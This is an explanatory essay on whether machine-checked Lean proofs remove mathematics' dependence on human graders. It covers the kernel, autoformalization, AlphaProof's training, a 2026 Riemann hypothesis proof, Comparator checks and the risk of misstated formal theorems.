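# Whether machine-checked proofs free mathematics from its dependence on human graders

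## How proofs are graded, and what a proof assistant checks

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from agreed assumptions to a conclusion by steps that another mathematician can verify. For most of the subject's history, people such as journal referees, competition markers and colleagues did the verifying. AI systems now write proofs too, at the level of both the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school pupils, and published research, and they write them faster than people can read them. This creates a grading bottleneck, in which human capacity to judge proofs limits how quickly mathematicians can accept AI results. It also limits how developers can train the systems, because training needs a verdict on every attempt.

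Proof assistants may offer a way past mathematics' dependence on human graders. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every logical step. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant that mathematicians and AI laboratories use most. Some hold that mathematics no longer needs human graders now that this software exists. Others reply that grading involves more than checking steps. Deciding between these views requires knowing what graders do and how much of it the software takes over.

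### What graders judge

No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on journals and on authors they trust. A journal editor usually sends a paper to between one and three referees. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited *Experimental Mathematics*, distinguishes whether the mathematics is correct from whether it is interesting. A human referee also tends to judge, in passing, whether the proof establishes the intended claim, since a flawless argument may prove something weaker than the result stated in the paper's title, or solve a related but different problem.

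The IMO's organisers choose the problems, so graders don't have to judge whether a problem is worth solving. According to the IMO, each solution receives a mark from 0 to 7 based on correctness, completeness and clarity. Coordinators from the host country agree on the mark with the leader and deputy leader of the contestant's team. vEnhance (2025), a blogger who served as a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, explains that markers start from a scheme written before the exam, which assigns points for typical kinds of partial progress. Both sides read the scripts before meeting to discuss the score. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture from a 2026 course, recounts that in July 2025 a Google system and an OpenAI model each reached a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 with proofs in ordinary prose, which people graded. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the same six problems in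 Lean.

Research mathematics is harder to grade. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that arose in the organisers' own research and whose proofs nobody had published. Its first round had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second round, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, mathematicians gathered in June 2026 to referee solutions to ten problems without knowing which system had written them. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The best model got six or seven of the ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

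Ten problems were enough to occupy a gathering of specialists, but training involves far more. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved olympiad problems in Lean in 2024, trained on roughly a million competition problems translated into formal language, and generated tens of millions of variants while it worked on the contest. Human markers could not have graded all its attempts. The developers used Lean's acceptance or rejection of each one as the training signal.

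### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Human grading was a bottleneck before AI. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long written argument with computer calculations that ruled out the possible counterexamples case by case. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to it.

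Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review dragged on for years until the referees became exhausted and quit. Full publication came nearly eight years after submission. The referees had tested many individual assertions and found them essentially correct every time. This left them with "a strong degree of conviction", according to the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015). Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, put its confidence at 99 percent. The referees had not found the proof wrong, but there was too much of it to check completely, so the journal published it without a complete certification. Its editors also issued a policy conceding that referees might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line.

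Hales had meanwhile decided to bypass them. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check down to the rules of logic. An international team finished it in 2014, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, with one part in another, Isabelle. The project took about 20 work-years and produced half a million lines. A laptop can recheck the main part in about five hours, but checking the nearly one thousand inequalities the proof relies on takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

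The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture is a stronger result than the panel could have delivered, but it does not verify the original text, which had exhausted the referees. During the formalization, the team rebuilt the argument around a new way of dividing space into cells and corrected hundreds of small errors. Hales and colleagues therefore do not claim that the original proof is free of error.

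Nor did human oversight end. Someone still had to ask whether the team had formalized the right theorem. The formal version concerns any set of points in space that lie at least 2 apart. For every such set, it asserts, there is a constant c such that a spherical container of radius r, for any r from 1 upwards, holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the points. A reader has to recognise Kepler's claim in this. The points are the centres of balls of radius 1. Each ball has a volume of 4π/3 and the container a volume of 4πr³/3, so N balls fill about N/r³ of the container. Dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to nothing as the container grows. The team deliberately kept the theory of volume out of the statement so that it would be simple to read, and added a separate theorem showing that its square root, its π and its distance function behave as a mathematician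 would expect.

This kind of audit needs much less expertise than refereeing did. Hales and colleagues estimate that any trained user of the two proof assistants could do most of it. They identified the greatest risk of error as a single statement that a person had translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light.

### A small theorem in Lean

Lean works on the same principles as HOL Light, and a very small theorem is enough to show them. The Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* includes a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A version with different names and slightly different commands looks like this:

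```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The line that begins with `def` defines `IsEven n` as an abbreviation for "there is a natural number k such that n equals 2 times k". The name is only a label for human readers, and the software would work equally well with `Blue n`.

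The next two lines, up to the sign `:=`, are the statement. The theorem is that, for natural numbers m and n, if m is even (assumption `hm`) and n is even (assumption `hn`), then m + n is even. A theorem's formal statement is its claim as written in Lean, together with the definitions the claim uses.

Everything after the word `by` is the proof, written as commands called tactics. The first `obtain` unpacks the assumption about m into a number j with m = 2j, and the second does the same for n, giving n = 2k. The last line supplies j + k as the number whose double is m + n, then uses `rw` to prove that this is correct. `rw` replaces m by 2j and n by 2k, then applies the distributive law, which is called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are then 2j + 2k, which completes the proof. If the last line had contained j + j by mistake, the rewriting would have stopped at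 2j + 2k = 2j + 2j, and Lean would have reported an unfinished goal.

So far only the tactics have run, and tactics are ordinary programs that may contain bugs. They produce a proof term, a single expression in Lean's core language that records the entire argument. In that language every claim is a type, in roughly the sense that "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the claim is an object of that type. A proof that a number is even is a pair made up of half the number and a proof that doubling this half gives the number. A proof of `sum_even` is then a function that takes two numbers, with such a pair for each, and returns a pair for their sum. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, computes the type of the proof term by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. It accepts the proof if the two match and rejects it otherwise.

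The Lean reference manual stresses that the kernel only checks proof terms, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The kernel rejects any bad term the tactic produces. *Introduction to Lean*, an earlier lecture in the same 2026 course, explains that tens of thousands of lines of surrounding software may contain errors without putting any theorem at risk, provided the kernel, at a couple of thousand lines, is right. The kernel also applies the same check whether the proof comes from a careless student or an AI system that guesses a million times.

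An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, starts its tutorial on this same theorem by stating the claim with `sorry`, then fills in the proof. Lean's *Axioms* explains that `sorry` uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, including falsehoods. Axioms are claims that Lean accepts without proof, and any user can add more.

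A finished theorem should therefore be checked with the command `#print axioms sum_even`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems it cites. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one picks an element from any nonempty collection, and one governs the construction that treats related objects as the same. If `sorryAx` is in the list, the proof of the theorem, or of something it relies on, is incomplete. This check is needed because the editor shows tick marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if that proof cites an unfinished lemma.

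Few theorems are as self-contained as this one. Most draw on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. People review additions to it. By October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. An author who needs a standard inequality can cite one from Mathlib that the kernel has already checked. Mathlib also supplies definitions. Its definition of an even number, which ZIB uses, requires n = r + r where the textbook has n = 2 * b. These two obviously agree, but definitions in modern geometry or analysis are built on dozens of layers of other definitions, and a reader needs training to see whether a formal version matches the one in the books.

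### What acceptance establishes

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. This is a stronger assurance of correctness than a referee's report because the kernel checks every step. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean checks whether a theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem means.

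The small theorem shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose an author types 4 instead of 2 in the definition, so that `IsEven n` means that n is a multiple of four. The statement still looks like "the sum of two even numbers is even", and the same proof still works, because the sum of two multiples of four is also a multiple of four. The kernel accepts the proof and the axiom audit is clean, but the theorem does not apply to 2 + 6, since neither number is a multiple of four.

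Contradictory assumptions cause another kind of failure. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which assumes that p is a prime number and also that p equals 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel accepts the proof that p is odd. A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the written one. Neither this theorem nor the previous example is faithful, but the software accepts both because they break no rule of logic.

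Relying on an accepted proof also means assuming that the kernel has no errors. The Lean manual recommends extra precautions, such as rechecking with separately written programs, for any proof that may come from a hostile source, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Kernel checking also does not measure a result's value, and Kontorovich gives the example that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

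### Translating mathematics into Lean

Until recently, people did all the translation from written mathematics into formal language, and it could take a lot of work, as Flyspeck's 20 work-years show. In autoformalization, an AI system does the translation, turning a paper into Lean code. The term covers two tasks that fail in different ways.

Translating a statement means turning a sentence such as "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into a formal statement. The result can end in `sorry` because it doesn't need a proof yet. The hard part is preserving the meaning, which the kernel can't check. Translating a proof means finding a term that the kernel accepts for a formal statement already fixed. The search is often enormous, but errors are harmless because the kernel rejects them and the system tries again. An AI system that is right once in a thousand attempts can therefore still be useful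 for translating proofs. The same error rate in translating statements would fill a library with checked proofs of the wrong theorems. People can inspect few of these statements when there are so many. Goedel-Prover's developers, for example, formalized 1.64 million competition statements to train their open system.

All this concerned mainly specialists until 2026, when, by Hales's account, autoformalization became practical. On September 4 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, 26 times the length of Flyspeck. Machine-written code is wordy (an AI-made formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning), so the ratio overstates the difference in content. Still, a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to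 finish it. Fermat's Last Theorem already had a published proof that mathematicians had long accepted. On September 8 OpenAI announced a new result, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, together with a formal proof in Lean. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture was completed sixteen years after the result was announced.

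## The view that proof checking replaces the human grader

The case for replacing human graders starts from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Similarly, someone looking for the factors of 8,633 may try more than twenty primes before reaching 89, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The person checking the answer does not need to know how the other person found it, or whether that person is clever or honest.

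Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe Lean in the same way, using the cryptographic term "certificate" for an object that establishes a claim for anyone who runs a simple check on it. In Lean, the proof term is the certificate and the kernel runs the check. The proof term may be far too long for anyone to read, but extra length only adds computer time.

In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford, de Moura (2026) summed up the view: "You only need to trust the small kernel." In one of his examples, the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. In another, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked in 2020 for a formal check of his own theorem because he still had small doubts about the proof. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it with only minor corrections.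 By de Moura's account, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, whereas a referee with the same limited understanding could not have vouched for the paper.

On this view, the prover's skill and honesty no longer matter. An unskilled prover submits more bad proofs, but the kernel rejects them. Users can follow the Lean manual's advice to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as hostile without presuming that AI systems are malicious. If they check every proof this way, they do not need to know whether the prover is honest. Referees of written proofs depend more on the author, because they rarely check every step and have to take some on trust.

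### The kernel's verdict as a training signal

Developers also benefit from proof checking that takes little effort. Google DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaProof on the results of Lean's checks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail, though newer systems have since overtaken AlphaProof.

AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. At each point in a proof, a neural network reads the remaining goals, suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and follows up the most promising. Before the reinforcement learning, the developers trained the network to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib's human-written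 proofs.

The system then needed problems to train on, and far too few existed in Lean. The developers collected about a million written problems and built a translator from Google's Gemini model, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. To improve the translator, they gave it problems that already had a correct formal version, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the correct version. Translations that passed became new training examples. The translator produced several versions of each problem, and the developers reran it on the collection as it improved, eventually producing about 80 million formal problems.

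Many of the translations were unfaithful. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the finished translator got 60 percent right at the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm in training. If the translator drops the word "positive" and makes a true claim false, the result is still a definite claim in Lean, and refuting it is useful practice. AlphaProof received each problem with a random instruction to prove or disprove it.

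Each tactic subtracted one point, so a proof of 12 steps scored −12 and a proof of 30 steps scored −30. If a proof split into separate goals, only the longest branch counted. The scoring favoured short proofs, but Lean's checker determined whether an attempt was a proof. The developers discarded failed attempts and trained the network on the steps of the proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. As the network improved, it solved harder problems, and the developers then trained it on those proofs too.

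People still did one part of AlphaProof's 2024 IMO run by hand. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as the contest released them. The automatic translator got two in five problems wrong, so AlphaProof might have spent days proving the wrong problem if it had relied on that translator. Four of the five problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, so a Gemini model guessed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, taking two to three days over each, and failed on the two in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

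Progress since then has been fast. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard with formal proofs at the 2025 IMO. On past problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, AlphaProof had solved 56 percent at its highest-compute setting. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. AI also got better at translating existing mathematics into formal proofs. Hales recounts that in September 2025 people still had to step in whenever the AI from the company Math Inc. got stuck formalizing the prime number theorem. By May 2026 a group at Meta had autoformalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

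### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The best evidence for the view is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

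and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out, so the hypothesis puts the tightest possible bound on the error when mathematicians estimate how many primes lie below a given number. Authors have built thousands of results on the assumption that it is true.

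According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive instead of publishing a paper. The archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The note describes the argument only in fragments, as a descendant of a method that had proved the analogous statement for curves over finite fields. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he chose not to release it.

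Referees would have had nothing to use, and nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on 20 November Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of another proof, by Alessandro Masullo. It was written without AI and was meant to prove a generalized form of the same hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers, with help from AI models, had reported problems in the argument. The draft was a tiny fraction of the length of the Lean proof, yet its correctness was still in doubt after months of expert attention.

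### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena. He proposed four questions to ask before believing that a Lean repository proves a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the four questions in turn.

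**Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and the communities note that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully. With the variables renamed and the conditions in a different order, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of z is 1/2. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, but in ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. Requiring that z is not 1 keeps that convention from affecting the hypothesis.

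Even short statements can be formalized incorrectly. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so people would discover the mistake. But if a mistake made a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "even" that covers only multiples of four, no failed proof would reveal it.

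Mathlib's definition also passed a test of its consequences. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040 the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ · n · log log n

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields this inequality in Lean. The inequality does not mention the zeta function at all. If Mathlib had defined that function wrongly, the derivation would probably have broken down.

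Whether the code compiles is a practical question, but it can be hard to answer for a large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until he had compiled the code himself on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported successful builds within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

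The theorem in Alpöge's library reads `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, but names in Lean are only labels, so this line doesn't establish that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Somewhere in 175,187 files, a dishonest or confused author could have defined a second `RiemannHypothesis` that means 1 + 1 = 2 and made the theorem refer to that one. The kernel would still accept the proof. Nobody could rule this out by reading the code, so the communities used a comparison tool.

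Lean's tool is called Comparator. Somebody whom the users trust first writes a short challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this file imported only Mathlib. The submitted library is the solution. Comparator then works in four steps:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, so that the solution's code cannot interfere with the check.
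2. It exports the challenge and the solution as plain data, in which every name leads to an actual definition.
3. It finds the theorem in both exports and tests whether the two statements match, along with every definition they rely on, directly or through other definitions.
4. It checks which axioms the solution's proof uses and passes the proof to the kernel.

A second `RiemannHypothesis` would fail at the third step, because its definition would differ from Mathlib's. De Moura illustrates the tool with a small challenge that leaves two blanks, a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. A solution that fills in 38 and proves 37 < 38 passes, but one that changed the 37 to 7 would fail.

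According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the sandbox holds and the kernel is correct. Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states what people meant, so a person still has to read it. But that file is short, and the person can rely on Mathlib for the rest instead of searching 17 million lines for a trick.

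The Riemann challenge contained five statements, one for the hypothesis and four for related theorems in the release. Checks with Comparator and a second, independent tool showed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

**Is the proof valid?** Buzzard's last question is whether a proof passes only because of a bug in the kernel. To address this, the communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All of them checked an exported copy of the proof, which is inert data, so malicious code in Lean's source files could not have affected them. The export is 62 gigabytes. According to Sutherland's log,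 one independent checker finished it in 28 minutes, and another accepted about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. The theorems depend only on the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses.

Some checking runs were still unfinished when the communities announced their verdict. No checker had rejected anything, and Lean's own kernel had accepted each file separately on the first day. But the kernel's run over the full export and the last stage of Comparator's run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were still in progress on the morning of 22 November.

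A second version of the proof soon made the remaining runs much less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five statements. It was about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed a complete five-hour Comparator run with six kernels the next day.

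Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A sceptic might worry that a model from the company behind the proof also operated the checking software. But both published their logs, and Sutherland posted the exported proof with instructions for checking it without AI, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who distrusts the agent can therefore run the same programs without it, consistent with the argument that proofs are easy to check.

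### How far the case generalizes

Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians had settled that the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, was the intended one, and that the result would be interesting, since the problem had been famous for more than a century. The only remaining question was whether the proof was correct, which a kernel can check.

Some statements in the same release lack this advantage. Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern such things as how many primes end in 7. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the wording clause by clause, points out that these statements were written for the release and don't come from Mathlib. Two of them would be false with "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", because they would then include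 genuine zeros with real part 0.

For these theorems, a match with the challenge file shows only that the library proves what the file states. Somebody still has to decide whether the file states the right claims. Rubinstein explained in writing why the five statements mean what number theorists mean by them. The communities certified the Riemann hypothesis itself and did not mention the others.

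All five statements together take up only twenty-odd lines, which an expert can study closely, but other statements need far more. On Xena, Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

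A completed proof does give some evidence that the definitions are correct. If Axiom's system had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof would not rule out a definition that let too many groups onto the list, because the resulting theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

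Those who hold the view can reply that reviewers need to vet each definition only once. After they approve it for Mathlib, any later theorem can use it, which makes the theorem's statement short enough to read. De Moura estimates that fewer than 1,000 definitions separate Mathlib from full coverage of modern research mathematics. If that is right, many more theorems could eventually be treated as the Riemann hypothesis was. People would still be grading, but once for each definition instead of once for each proof. Research that introduces new concepts would keep adding definitions for them to vet.

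The problem's fame also mattered because it brought volunteers. Dozens of people compiled a huge library within a day because they badly wanted to know whether the proof was right. Few results attract so much effort. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 290 of them with Lean code. When Buzzard wrote his post the following month, nobody had systematically applied his four questions to the whole collection, although he had no reason to expect failures. In around 38 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove in full Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

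## The view that grading moves from the proof to the statement

The Lean code that OpenAI released with its paper on Lech's conjecture may contain no logical errors, but a reader can find the gap between the code's main theorem and the paper's only by comparing the two. On a second view of formal checking, the computer checks the proof, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author meant.

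In *Asking the Right Question*, a Stanford blog essay, Miranda (2026) argues for this division of labour. Miranda's colleagues worry that AI models write faster than anyone can read, so researchers skim the output, trust it and move on. Miranda replies that checking a proof and checking its statement are separate tasks. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement is short. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. Miranda warns that skimming the statement is no safer than skimming the proof, and considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof at all, because an unproved claim at least looks unproved.

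This can greatly reduce how much a reader has to check. For ten results that OpenAI released with Lean code, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader must check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### Misstating Fermat's Last Theorem

Even a one-line statement can go wrong. With different letters, Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem reads:

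```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The statement is false because `ℕ` includes 0. A correct version has to assume that x and y are both positive. Ruling out only x = y = z = 0 would still leave counterexamples such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

Lean compiles the faulty definition because a false claim can still be well formed, and people notice the mistake only when nobody can prove the claim.

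Now suppose the author excludes zero but accidentally adds the assumption that k is a multiple of 4. Fermat himself proved the case of fourth powers in the seventeenth century, and every multiple of 4 follows from it, because x⁸ is the fourth power of x², x¹² is the fourth power of x³, and so on. Lean would accept a short, elementary proof, and a careless reader would mistake the result for Fermat's Last Theorem, which stood open for more than 350 years. An accidental assumption that z is less than x would be worse still, because the left side would always be larger than the right and the proof would take only a line or two.

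The first version claims more than Fermat did and the others claim less. Which kind of error does the damage depends on whether the AI system proves the statement or refutes it:

| Formal statement | Example | What a checked proof would establish | What a checked disproof would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than intended | Zero allowed | The intended theorem and more | Nothing about the intended theorem |
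| Weaker than intended | Exponent a multiple of 4 | Only part of the intended theorem | That the intended theorem is false |

A system told to prove or refute `FermatAttempt` would refute it immediately, and the kernel would accept the refutation. Nobody would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because everyone knows it is true. With an obscure conjecture, people might well believe the system had found a real counterexample.

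Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted a weakening error in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to see whether any checker would catch it. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the even number, Karazoupis required their sum minus the even number to equal zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the new requirement for every even number from 6 upwards.

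The statement used Lean's standard arithmetic and its standard definition of a prime, with no added axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks. Evaluating it at 20 exposed the error, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even targets, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only when the target was 6. The experiment shows a flaw in the statement, while the kernels worked correctly. An author could easily make the same mistake in good faith, because "p + q = n" and "p + q − n = 0" are interchangeable on paper.

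### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Stating Goldbach's conjecture requires only arithmetic and prime numbers. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs 10,000 extra lines because Mathlib still lacks constructions such as the cycle class map, which links geometric shapes to the algebra used to classify them. Checking that statement requires research-level reading, although Miranda describes the task of checking a statement as short.

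Checking the statement can also take a lot of work, as it does for the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, but someone has to find them and read them. At 40 lines to the page, they would fill 140 pages. Buzzard could not find anyone who had carefully checked the hardest definitions, which suggests that few people volunteer for this work even when the theorem is famous.

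Many theorems in current journals can't yet be stated in Lean. A post on bubbles.town describes a project to formalize the statements, but not the proofs, of the main theorems in recent *Annals of Mathematics* papers. The team had done this for about 20 percent of the papers published since 2020, after adding many new definitions to Mathlib. The remaining papers often involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define.

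Supporters of proof checking propose vetting each definition once and reusing it, which would reduce the reading. But people do the vetting for Mathlib, and Ilin (2026) complains in *Lean Pool* that their strict review holds the library to linear growth while AI systems produce formal mathematics ever faster. The reviewers of definitions would then become the grading bottleneck. Tau Ceti deals with this by having AI systems write the mathematics and other AI systems criticise it, following plans that people draw up. Ilin's own archive, Lean Pool, holds 211 projects and over three million lines. It also uses AI reviewers, which have caught statements that did not match their descriptions, but nobody has independently measured how many mismatches they missed.

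### Whether a proof vouches for its statement

Buzzard's best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof rules out any mistake that would make the theorem false, but not one that weakens it, such as a definition that lets extra groups onto the list.

Axiom could guard against extra groups by also proving the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. But if one entry on the list were defined as "any finite simple group", both theorems would be true but worthless, and somebody would have to read the definition to notice.

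The difficulty of a proof is also evidence about whether the formal statement is right. Any number theorist would suspect the statement if a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took only two pages. If a formal proof closely follows a known argument and needs all of it, the statement is much less likely to have been weakened by accident, because a weaker statement would probably have made some part of the argument unnecessary. This evidence is weaker when an AI system proves a new result, because there may be no earlier argument to compare with the formal one, and nobody may have read the formal one.

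Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case. The theorem about a prime number equal to 4 has an easy proof precisely because it applies to nothing, so the existence of the proof counts for very little. A better check is to ask the author for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. No such number exists for that theorem, and the request would expose the problem at once. (The check does not suit every lemma. A proof by contradiction is full of true statements about an object that turns out not to exist.)

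Somebody proposed the Hodge statement for *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of unproved statements in Lean. The collection includes a warning that it is hard to formalize a statement accurately without its proof. These are the statements that most need to be right in advance, because an AI system may spend days trying to settle them.

### Testing definitions

Authors can test their definitions before proving the main theorem by proving small facts that ought to be true. For example, trying to prove that 2 is even exposes the faulty definition of an even number as a multiple of four.

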